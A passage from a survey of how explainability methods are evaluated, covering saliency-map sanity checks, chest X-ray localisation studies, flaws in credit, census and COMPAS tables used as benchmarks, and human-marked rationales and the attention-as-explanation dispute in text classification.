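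Several later papers changed either the methods or the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) used the gradients for all the labels instead of only the chosen one, and let the labels compete for each pixel. With this small change, gradient times input passes the test.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from contradictory results of two kinds of test on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation did badly in a test that randomised the model's weights, but it clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a removal test that replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones.

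They offer two reasons. First, the usual measure of similarity between maps is close to its lowest when the maps are statistically unrelated, so a method that returned random noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map must still leave the lake unhighlighted, however much the layers above them change.

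Strong activity in the intact layers also tends to stay influential. According to a theorem in the paper, if two groups of units are the same size and one is ten times as active, the less active group has about a 3% chance of contributing more when the weights are random.

The argument about lower layers no longer applies once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation still produced the same picture at that point. Binder and colleagues would still use the check to decide whether an explanation responds to the model at all, but never to rank methods that pass. They also report that Sundararajan and Taly had already answered the criticism of Integrated Gradients in 2018 by showing that it passes if the signs of the attributions are kept.

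*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposed two fixes, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. One averages over samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps. Both made the results more reliable in Hedström's experiments.

The result of the parameter test can depend more on the model than on the explanation method. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the test to three object detectors, networks that find and name several things in one photograph, and scored the change in the maps by eye. With the detector EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both scored 7. With an older detector, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients 5. They used only 15 images, so the exact scores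 mean little. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because this network has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. Chaszczewicz (2023) reviews the dispute in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* and concludes that no sanity check can be used to judge a saliency method independently of the task.

### From small pictures to chest X-rays

MNIST and CIFAR images lack much of what makes larger images hard to explain. An object that covers 1% of a 28-by-28 or 32-by-32 image has only eight to ten pixels, so these datasets can hardly test whether a method finds something small in a large scene. MNIST images also have nothing around the digit that a model could wrongly rely on.

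Image size affects explanation methods too. DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network, reduces a 320-by-320 image to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and Grad-CAM computes its heatmap on that grid. Without changes, the same network would reduce a CIFAR image to a single cell, and the heatmap would be uniform. Researchers need a different network for small images, so a Grad-CAM result on CIFAR may not carry over to the networks hospitals would use.

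Chest X-rays are a much harder case because signs of disease can be faint and can appear in many places, but radiologists can outline them. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared saliency maps with such outlines. Its dataset, CheXlocalize, covers ten kinds of finding in X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the findings independently to provide a human score for comparison. The maps located findings less accurately than the radiologists did. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) used nine of the ten findings to test language models that accept images, again alongside Grad-CAM and human readers.

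In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both networks on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 of the Stanford findings, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. The points radiologists chose fell inside it 88.8% of the time.

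The results behind the average differ widely between findings. For DenseNet-121, the peak was in the right place for 96% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images, but for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in the Hanoi images. Enlarged hearts, like MNIST digits, are easy to locate because they are always in roughly the same place.

In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) measured how much of a good score comes from position alone. Qiu turned each heatmap into a box and compared it with boxes that radiologists had drawn on the NIH images. A predicted box counted as correct if at least a tenth of it lay on the marked area. As a control, Qiu moved the predicted box without changing its size, in some cases to the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box was correct every time. Over all eight findings, Grad-CAM's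 boxes were correct 55% of the time and the best control boxes 41%. Grad-CAM and its forerunner, class activation mapping, reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the seven findings other than enlarged hearts.

On the Stanford outlines, the moved boxes did slightly better than Grad-CAM (60.6% against 59.8%). The task was possible, because radiologists did better than moved versions of their own boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings Qiu could use.

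Like other human annotations, these outlines and boxes measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Qiu's own method, PACE, combines the classifier's map with a second map of how unusual each part of the X-ray is, from a network trained without disease labels. PACE matched the radiologists' boxes on the NIH images more often than Grad-CAM did, but it was the least faithful of the three methods when Qiu covered parts of the image and recorded the effect on the classifier.

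Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a heatmap can help a doctor notice when the classifier is wrong. For each positive finding, they measured how concentrated the heatmap was on the chest, as a rough measure of whether it looked plausible. They then calculated how often a correct finding scored higher than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. On the NIH images, this was 48% for DenseNet-121 and 52% for the transformer, compared with 65% and 66% when they used the classifier's confidence as the score. When they added the heatmap score to a detector based on confidence, they could rule out a gain of more than about one percentage point at any site.

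For DenseNet-121, the relationship between the heatmap score and errors reversed between hospitals, which a study at a single hospital could not have detected. At equal model confidence, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors in the NIH images but fewer in Hanoi. As a result, a rule fitted to the NIH data performed worse in Hanoi when it included the heatmaps. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the change came from differences in the mix of findings at each site.

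Both networks passed the parameter test. After Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer, the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but they were almost useless for spotting mistakes.

### Where MNIST is still useful

One counterexample refutes a general claim, and MNIST can supply one with little effort. For example, comparing heatmaps from a trained and an untrained network on a single digit may be enough to refute the claim that a method's heatmaps always reveal whether a network has learned anything. A counterexample does not support a broader conclusion, however. The failure of guided backpropagation on digits refuted the claim that its maps always reflect training, but it did not establish that they never do.

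MNIST also makes control experiments easier to run. The label test requires a second network trained on shuffled labels, and Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Kiourti and colleagues wanted their robustness measure to reflect the explanation method rather than the quality of the network, so they trained a good network and a deliberately poor one for each of their datasets, stopping the poor one after one or two passes through the training data. It also takes little work to delete half a digit or add a circle, and the researcher then knows which part of the image the network has to use.

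Success on MNIST is much weaker evidence. Gradient times input produces a digit-shaped heatmap even when the network's weights are random, and a ranking of methods on digits may reverse on ImageNet. A researcher who presents such a heatmap as a success should at least show the map for an untrained network beside it. For X-rays, Qiu's moved boxes are the equivalent precaution, and they take almost no extra work once the heatmaps exist.

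## What can credit, census and criminal-justice tables show?

An explanation of a credit model refers to columns by name, such as "savings" or "age", and in some of the standard tables a column doesn't contain what its name suggests. Readers have to trust the names, whereas they can look at a photograph and see what an explanation has highlighted. But these tables have an advantage over images, because models trained on them can be simple enough for a researcher to work out exactly what they do and check explanations against that.

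### Who collected the tables, and what a row is

Each row of Adult describes a person who answered a US Census Bureau survey. One of the dataset's 14 columns is a survey weight, which is the number of people in the population whom the respondent represents, not a characteristic of the respondent. Two other columns give the same level of education, one as a name and the other as a number, so a model can rely on either.

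Each row of German Credit is a loan from a bank in southern Germany, and the label records whether the borrower repaid it properly. The bank had approved all these loans, so a model trained on them can't learn how the bank chose whom to refuse.

Three other credit tables are common. HELOC is FICO's table of applications for home-equity credit. Give Me Some Credit comes from a 2011 competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Each row describes a borrower, with columns such as monthly income and number of dependents, and the task is to predict financial distress within two years. Taiwan Default covers the credit-card customers of a Taiwanese bank in 2005. The columns include six months of bills and payments, and the task is to predict whether the customer will default the following month.

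The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial risk score that some US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), ProPublica matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth. Each row represents a defendant. A datasheet, *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, lists the score itself and whether the person reoffended as possible labels.

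Researchers sometimes confuse the COMPAS table with another one. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes its 6,172 COMPAS rows as defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the same description but reports 18,876 rows, more than the 11,757 defendants in ProPublica's full file.

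The label in *OpenXAI* also appears to be the risk score, although the paper describes the task as deciding who should get bail. *OpenXAI* lists the two classes as unbalanced, whereas 45% of the people in ProPublica's two-year file reoffended. Its models reach 85% accuracy, compared with the 75.84% that Allana and colleagues reached when predicting reoffending. If the label is the score, explanations of these models show what predicts a company's risk score rather than what predicts crime.

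### Faithful explanations of faulty columns

The statistician Ulrike Grömping's corrected version of German Credit shows how badly a wrong column meaning can mislead. The original documentation gives the wrong meaning for all four codes in the column for the borrower's checking account.

| Code | Original meaning | Corrected meaning | Borrowers | Repaid properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A11 | Overdrawn | No checking account | 274 | 51% |
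| A12 | 0 to under 200 marks | Overdrawn | 269 | 61% |
| A13 | 200 marks or more | 0 to under 200 marks | 63 | 78% |
| A14 | No checking account | 200 marks or more | 394 | 88% |

With the original meanings, people without a checking account look like the safest borrowers. Suppose a model trained on this table rejects an applicant whose account is overdrawn. A counterfactual explanation could be that the model would approve the loan if the applicant had no account. This explanation would be faithful to the model, but anyone who followed it would close a bank account for no reason.

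Two other columns have similar faults. The original documentation lists 963 of the 1,000 borrowers as foreign workers, but the true number is 37. The column for sex and marital status gives single men the same code as women who are or have been married, so it doesn't reliably identify a borrower's sex. *OpenXAI* nevertheless uses German Credit to compare the quality of explanations for men and women, so any difference it found there is not a clean difference between the sexes.

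A less obvious problem with HELOC is that it uses negative numbers as special codes. According to FICO's documentation, −7 in the column for months since the last late payment means that there has been no late payment. *OpenXAI* treats all 23 columns as ordinary numbers, which places applicants with no late payments next to those who paid late this month. An attribution for this column therefore mixes two opposite meanings.

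COMPAS has problems with which people are in the table and what their labels mean. To measure reoffending over two years, ProPublica needed to follow each person for two years, up to April 2016. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied this requirement only to people who did not reoffend. It therefore kept 998 reoffenders who were assessed too late for two years of follow-up, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

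The effect depends on the type of explanation. In a logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns and converts the total into a probability, extra cases of one outcome mainly raise the constant term. If the extra reoffenders resemble the others, the weights and the attributions based on them hardly change. But someone whose predicted risk should be 45% now gets about 54%. With a cut-off at 50%, a counterfactual explanation would list changes this person could make to avoid being flagged, although the correct model would not have flagged them.

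The error also lets a model predict reoffending from the assessment date, since everyone in the file whom the county assessed after 1 April 2014 reoffended. If a model uses the date this way, a faithful explanation would give the date a high score and expose the error, but researchers usually drop the date column before training.

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues object more broadly that the records contain arrests, not crimes, and that arrests depend partly on where and whom the police stop. In their slides, they also list racial bias in the criminal-history columns and note that officials recorded a defendant's race by observation instead of asking. An explanation that earlier arrests raise the risk of reoffending may be correct about the model, but the accurate statement for the defendant is that earlier arrests raise the predicted chance of another arrest.

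Using the risk score as the label doesn't avoid this problem. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that Black defendants receive scores 12% to 19% higher than other defendants with the same criminal history and other recorded characteristics. A model trained to imitate the score can therefore predict it better by using race or columns correlated with it.

The fault in Adult is its $50,000 income threshold. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues calculated that this was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. An explanation of an Adult model therefore describes what distinguishes high earners from everyone else. A column that separates poor people from those on middle incomes may be given almost no importance, and a different threshold could change which columns seem important.

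### When a simple model does as well

*OpenXAI* is a public benchmark for feature attributions, with seven real tables and one synthetic table. Agarwal and colleagues trained two models on each table, a logistic regression and a neural network with two layers of 100 units. The accuracies below are for the test rows, usually a random fifth of the table.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Network's gain, in points |
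|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 64.00% | 61.50% | −2.50 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 93.79% | 93.43% | −0.36 |
| COMPAS | 85.26% | 85.02% | −0.24 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 80.19% | 80.87% | +0.68 |
| Adult | 83.25% | 84.62% | +1.37 |
| HELOC | 72.35% | 73.92% | +1.57 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 69.48% | 77.92% | +8.44 |
| Synthetic | 81.76% | 90.32% | +8.56 |

The two models' accuracies are within three percentage points of each other on every real table except Pima. The gap is three people out of 1,235 on COMPAS and five out of 200 on German Credit. Both models do worse on German Credit than a rule that calls every loan good, which would be right 70% of the time. This is partly because Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the training to stop the models from always predicting the more common class. An accuracy above 93% on Give Me Some Credit is less impressive than it looks, because about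 93% of the borrowers in the original file avoided serious trouble.

Simple models probably do well here because people designed many of the columns to predict the outcome. More late payments or a higher debt ratio usually means more risk, and a weighted sum captures most of that. The table also omits much of what determines whether someone repays, such as a later illness or job loss, and this limits both kinds of model. In the synthetic data, by contrast, the rule for the label differs between groups of rows. A single weighted sum can't represent that, and the network does much better.

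This leaves less for an explanation method to reveal. Anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression, so an explanation of the network is useful mainly where the network works differently. Such differences can matter even when they don't improve accuracy, since one model may rely on sex and the other on occupation. But the usual argument for explanation methods, which Agarwal and colleagues also give, is that complex models are often more accurate, and their own results support this only weakly for tables like these.

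### Logistic-regression weights as an answer key

A logistic regression is useful for a benchmark because its weights are known. *OpenXAI* treats them as the correct explanation. One of its measures is the fraction of column pairs that an explanation ranks in the same order as the weights, so a random explanation scores about 0.5. On HELOC, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) all scored 1.000. LIME scored 0.923, SHAP 0.603 and gradient times input 0.599.

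The perfect scores follow from calculus. If the model's output is p and column i has weight wᵢ, the gradient for that column is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × wᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every column, so the gradients always rank the columns as the weights do, and no experiment was needed to show this.

Integrated Gradients gets its perfect score only because *OpenXAI* switches off the multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline value, which leaves a result proportional to the weights. With the multiplication on, the method would have had the same problem as gradient times input.

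SHAP does badly because it measures what sets an applicant apart from the average, while the answer key consists of the model's weights. If an applicant's debt is exactly average, SHAP assigns debt a value of zero, however large its weight, which counts as a mistake under the answer key. The weights are the same for every applicant, so a method that ignored the applicant and printed the same list each time would get a perfect score, which is a strange standard for explanations of individual decisions.

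Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, make this objection to two earlier papers that used regression coefficients in the same way. They add that LIME's coefficients need converting before comparison with the model's weights, because they refer to rescaled columns.

*OpenXAI* also has a measure that doesn't use the key. It adds a little random noise to the columns with the highest scores and records how far the output moves. On HELOC, the average movement was 0.076 for gradients and LIME, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. Small changes to a logistic regression's input move its output in proportion to the weights, so this measure gives higher scores to the same methods as the key does and isn't independent confirmation.

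The benchmark's synthetic generator, SynthGauss, was meant to provide a better answer key. It produces well-separated clusters of rows, with columns that are independent within each cluster. For each cluster, it randomly chooses about a quarter of the columns to affect the label and gives them random weights between −1 and 1. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to prevent a model from using a column that merely correlates with those that affect the label. They argue that the most accurate possible model must use the chosen columns.

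That guarantee doesn't cover a model that falls short of the best possible accuracy, as a logistic regression must when the rule changes between clusters. Even the best model has to identify a row's cluster before it can apply the right rule, and the columns that reveal the cluster may be marked irrelevant there in the answer key. The gradient can be zero for these columns, because a tiny change doesn't move a row into another cluster. SHAP replaces values with ones from other rows, which may move the row into another cluster, so it can correctly credit these columns and receive a lower score as a result.

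The published scores for logistic regression on the synthetic data don't seem to be based on the planted reasons. Gradients again score 1.000, although the planted weights differ between clusters and the regression has only one set of weights. That score is possible only if the explanations were compared with the regression's own weights.

### Models whose parts add up

Carmichael and Scheirer wanted a key that allows for curves and interactions. They used additive models, whose output is a sum of separate parts, each depending on only some of the columns:

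F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂, x₃) + …

The value of each part for a given row is its true contribution to the output. The study then converted the explanations to the same units. For LIME, this meant undoing the rescaling and multiplying each coefficient by the column's value. For SHAP, it meant adding back the average contribution that the method subtracts.

A part such as f₂ is difficult to compare with most explanations, because most methods score x₂ and x₃ separately. Carmichael and Scheirer compare the sum of those scores with the value of f₂. This is fair to methods that can't express interactions, but lenient. If f₂ contributes 3, scores of 3 and 0 are rated the same as scores of −5 and 8.

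One study tested two kinds of additive model on real tables, one made of smooth curves and the other of small neural networks. The error is the cosine distance between the true and reported contributions, which is 0 when the two are exactly proportional.

| Dataset and model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS, neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| HELOC, smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
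| HELOC, neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |

SHAP did little better than random scores on HELOC in *OpenXAI*, but in Carmichael and Scheirer's study it is almost perfect and LIME is far behind. The two studies use different models, but the main reason for the change is the answer key. When an additive model has no interactions, each feature's SHAP value is by definition its contribution minus the average of that contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer add the averages back, so SHAP should match their key up to sampling error, just as gradients had to match the weights.

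LIME has the opposite problem. It could estimate the model's slope exactly and still fail this test. Suppose one part of the model is x², and x is 3. The true contribution is 9, but the slope at that point is 6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 18.

The more informative results come from 2,000 randomly generated formulas, many with interactions. Errors grew for all five methods as the formulas used more columns and more complicated interactions, though SHAP remained the best. Some methods often failed to return any explanation, and LIME succeeded on only 39% of the formulas, mostly the simpler ones. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that we shouldn't expect a method that does poorly on additive models to do well on ordinary networks, which contain more interactions. That is a fair inference about failures, but SHAP's near-zero errors on COMPAS and HELOC are weak evidence that it would do well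 on such networks.

### Rules that should hold for every row

Tables also make it possible to check some explanations against every possible row, which would be very hard to do with photographs. These explanations are rules that the prediction will stay the same as long as a few columns keep their values. The program Anchor finds such rules by trying variations of a row. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) translated models made of many small decision trees into logical formulas, so that a solver could search all possible rows for one that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction.

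In one example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explains this with the rule that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad also fits the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver can also build a correct rule by starting with all the column values and dropping each one it can prove unnecessary. For the viper, this gives six conditions instead of four.

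Anchor's rules had exceptions for more than 99% of rows in two of the five datasets tested, and for more than 80% in two others. These figures overstate the practical problem, because the exceptions can come from any possible row, including combinations that never occur, such as a five-year-old widow with a doctorate. At least one exception, the toad, did appear in the data.

### Counterfactuals and columns that can't change

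Researchers usually score counterfactual explanations on whether they change the prediction, how few columns they alter and how close they stay to the original row. These scores are easy to calculate for a table, but an explanation can score well and still be useless as advice. For example, a search that can change any column may raise a 22-year-old applicant's age to 35, a change the applicant cannot make.

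A fair test of counterfactual explanations has to fix some columns and restrict others. Sex and country of birth should stay the same, and age can rise but not fall. *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations* (Sajja, Mukherjee and Dwivedi, 2023) points out that people can't get younger while gaining qualifications. Education and age therefore have to change together.

These restrictions affect the distance scores that explanation methods receive. Suppose a model computes 2 × age + savings, with both columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and an applicant needs another 0.4 points. A method that can change age only has to raise it by 0.2, but a method that must keep age fixed has to raise savings by 0.4. The second method's suggested row is twice as far from the original row as the first's. Comparing these distances is meaningful only if both methods have to keep the same columns fixed.

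COMPAS is a poor choice for testing counterfactual explanations, since defendants can't change their age, race or past arrests, and these make up much of the table. German Credit has more features that an applicant could change, such as the size and length of the loan. But 13 of its 20 columns are categories, and there is no obvious distance between a loan for a car and a loan for furniture, so the researcher has to choose one. That choice affects which counterfactual is nearest.

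A counterfactual may also be unrealistic even when each change is possible on its own. In an example from Sajja and colleagues, lowering only a person's body mass index might change a model's diabetes prediction, but people at low risk usually differ in glucose tolerance and insulin too. Their method therefore favours counterfactuals that resemble real members of the desired class. It judges resemblance with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct rows and does so badly for unusual ones. This helps against impossible combinations but not against wrong column meanings, because an applicant with code A14 in German Credit looks normal whatever the code means.

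### How many rows a comparison needs

If two explanation methods are equally good, each should win on about half of the test rows. In a sample of n rows, the standard error of the winning share is √(0.25/n). A fifth of German Credit is 200 rows, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A method that wins on 55% of those rows is only 1.4 standard errors from a tie, which could easily be luck. A fifth of Adult is about 9,800 rows, so the same 55% share would be about 10 standard errors from a tie.

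A test needs 400 rows for a 55% share to be two standard errors from a tie. *OpenXAI* uses up to 1,000 test rows per table, which is enough when at least 400 are available. *Rethinking Stability* used 100 rows each from German Credit, COMPAS and Adult, so 55% would be only one standard error from a tie. Comparisons between groups are even weaker because the groups can be small. German Credit has 37 foreign workers, so a random test set would contain about seven.

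More rows don't remove other sources of uncertainty. The calculation treats the trained model as fixed, but retraining from a different starting point may produce a network that is easier or harder to explain. More rows also don't help if the test's settings determine which method scores best. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* and warned that results on tabular data often change when researchers adjust a test's parameters.

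The two papers led by Agarwal, for example, both measure stability, or robustness to small changes in the input. *Rethinking Stability* found SmoothGrad the most stable method on average. In *OpenXAI*, it was among the least stable, scoring roughly 10 to 15 on a logarithmic scale where lower is better, while Integrated Gradients scored about 2. The number of rows can't explain a gap that large. The papers differ in their definitions, settings and some of their tables, and *OpenXAI* presents its stability results as specific to its chosen settings.

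### Replacements, and why the old tables remain

Ding and colleagues proposed replacing Adult with tables from a more recent Census Bureau survey. Their income table has more than 1.6 million rows for a single year, and researchers can choose the income threshold. Other tasks cover employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house. For German Credit, the replacement is Grömping's corrected version.

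There is no equivalent for COMPAS, because even a cleaner file would record arrests instead of crimes. *It's COMPASlicated* argues that such datasets are a poor fit for benchmarking, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports advice not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new methods.

Researchers still use the old tables despite published criticism. Allana and colleagues, and Cedro and Martens, used them in 2025 and 2026. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues chose Adult and COMPAS as "widely used benchmarks" for a system that withholds a prediction when its explanation is poor.

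Results from Stradiotti and colleagues also suggest that the old tables may make a new method look better than it is. They measured how often their system rated a good explanation above a bad one, where chance is 0.5. It scored 0.99 on COMPAS and 0.94 on Adult, but only 0.77 and 0.67 on two medical datasets. Part of the difference may come from how they simulated human judgements of the explanations, since they used clinical guidelines for the medical data only.

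*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) is unusually open about why researchers keep using COMPAS. The paper accepts Bao and colleagues' objections, but its method improves on one that other researchers had demonstrated on COMPAS, and readers need to compare the two. It therefore presents the COMPAS results only as a technical comparison and warns that the table contains no reliable ground truth.

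## What can film reviews, annotated passages and question sets show?

Anyone who can read a film review can say which words make it favourable, whereas a table of credit data needs documentation to interpret. Researchers can therefore ask people to mark the words that justify a label, and compare an explanation with those marks. But because the text is easy to understand, people can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. Large language models make this problem worse because they write fluent reasoning that looks like an explanation whether or not the answer depended on it.

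### Reviews and news articles

The texts in three standard classification sets differ greatly in length. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has 10,662 sentences from film reviews, each with a sentiment rating from 1 to 5. Most studies drop the neutral sentences and merge the rest into two classes, a version often called SST2. IMDB has 50,000 complete reviews, half for training and half for testing. AG News has 496,835 articles from more than 2,000 sources, and researchers use a few of its categories. In the versions prepared for *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), the average text has 19 words in SST, 179 in IMDB and 36 in AG News.

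The sets also differ in how many words determine the label. A favourable review usually contains several favourable phrases, so a model can still classify the review correctly if one is removed. In a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, a single phrase is enough to make a comment toxic.

Some IMDB reviews state a numerical rating. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite two earlier studies of BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as classification. Those studies found that when a review contained a phrase like "7 / 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of the text. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would highlight the rating, whereas a person asked to justify the label might well highlight the praise.

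### Passages with the evidence marked

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven datasets in which people marked words into a common format. The marked words are called a rationale. The agreement figures below are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Task | Items | Average words | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Say whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome in a clinical trial | 9,889 | 4,761 | Not measured |
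| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia passage | 10,671 | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Tell positive from negative reviews | 2,000 | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Say whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Say whether a proposed answer is correct | 32,091 | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Answer a common-sense question | 10,917 | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 944,816 | 16 | 0.74 |

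The e-SNLI count can't be the number of distinct sentence pairs, because the set adds marks to SNLI, which has only about 570,000 pairs. HateXplain, which is not part of ERASER, has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and if they chose hateful or offensive, they highlighted the words that led them to that label.

Some of the agreement figures are less reliable than they look. The FEVER figure comes from 24 documents. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues hired two annotators and compared each with the majority, which for two people presumably means the words both had marked. Each annotator would then match almost all of the majority's words automatically, which fits the reported recall of 0.99. The precision of 0.69 is more informative, because it implies that about three in ten of the words one annotator marked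 were not marked by the other. Even an explanation that matched one annotator exactly would therefore differ noticeably from another annotator's marks.

Annotations depend as much on the instructions as on the annotators' judgement. In e-SNLI, each item has a premise and a hypothesis. If the hypothesis followed from the premise, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise. If the two contradicted each other, they had to mark at least one word in each. If the pair was neutral, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. A model has to compare the two sentences in all three cases, but an explanation that highlights the premise of a neutral pair always counts as wrong.

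Many annotators also stopped once they had marked enough evidence to justify the label. Their marks are sufficient but not comprehensive, so an explanation loses points if it highlights an equally good sentence they left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected comprehensive marks for parts of three datasets, with doctors marking the clinical trial reports.

Scores also depend on the length of the passages that annotators marked. One ERASER measure divides the number of words that the explanation and the rationale share by the number that either includes, and counts a result above 0.5 as a match. In most of the sets, annotators marked whole sentences. If an explanation picks out only the decisive word in a marked sentence of 20 words, it scores 1/20 and doesn't count as a match. In Movie Reviews, where annotators marked shorter phrases, a one-word explanation would score higher.

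### When marks can say something about the model

Agreement with these marks measures plausibility, since the annotators never saw the model. ERASER measures faithfulness separately, through comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is a deletion test that removes the whole rationale selected by the model or explanation method in one step. Sufficiency tests whether the model reaches the same prediction from the rationale alone. For example, a classifier might give a review an output of 0.98, which falls to 0.95 without "brilliant" and to 0.40 without both "brilliant" and "moving". An explanation that selects only "brilliant" gets a comprehensiveness of 0.03, although the classifier may have used the word. The score is low because the review repeats its praise, and the same explanation might have scored well on a review with a single favourable word.

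Human marks can bear on faithfulness in two situations. Some models first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. The selection is then faithful by construction, and comparing it with the marks shows whether the model relies on the evidence people would use. (The part that makes the selection has read the whole text, however, and its own reasons remain hidden.)

In the other situation, the text contains no useful evidence outside the marked words. If a model is accurate on the full text but could only guess without those words, it must be using some of them. This situation is hard to arrange with film reviews, because a classifier can often predict the sentiment from the unmarked words, but researchers can create it by planting the evidence themselves.

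### The attention dispute

In 2019, two papers reached apparently opposite conclusions about a popular kind of explanation, partly because some of the datasets could not test the claim. Both studied LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and produce a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the hidden states accordingly:

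h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The model makes its prediction from h. People often drew the weights as a heatmap and took the heavily weighted words to be the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace tested this reading by comparing the weights with gradients, shuffling the weights among the words, and searching for the most different set of weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model gave most weight to "waste". Other weights, concentrated on words such as "was", produced the same output of 0.01, and random shuffling typically changed the output by only 0.006. They found many such cases in every dataset and concluded that attention weights don't provide meaningful explanations.

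Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, tested whether the models needed attention by training the same network with every word given the same fixed weight. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (1 is perfect), for the six datasets they took from the earlier paper. The last column gives Jain and Wallace's rank correlation between attention and gradients for each of the two classes.

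| Dataset | Average words | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Gain | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | 0.47, 0.38 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.42, 0.43 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| SST | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.40, 0.38 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.08, 0.13 |
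| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.42, 0.35 |

Learning the attention weights made almost no difference on the two news sets. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both sets as unsuitable for testing whether attention explains a model's predictions.

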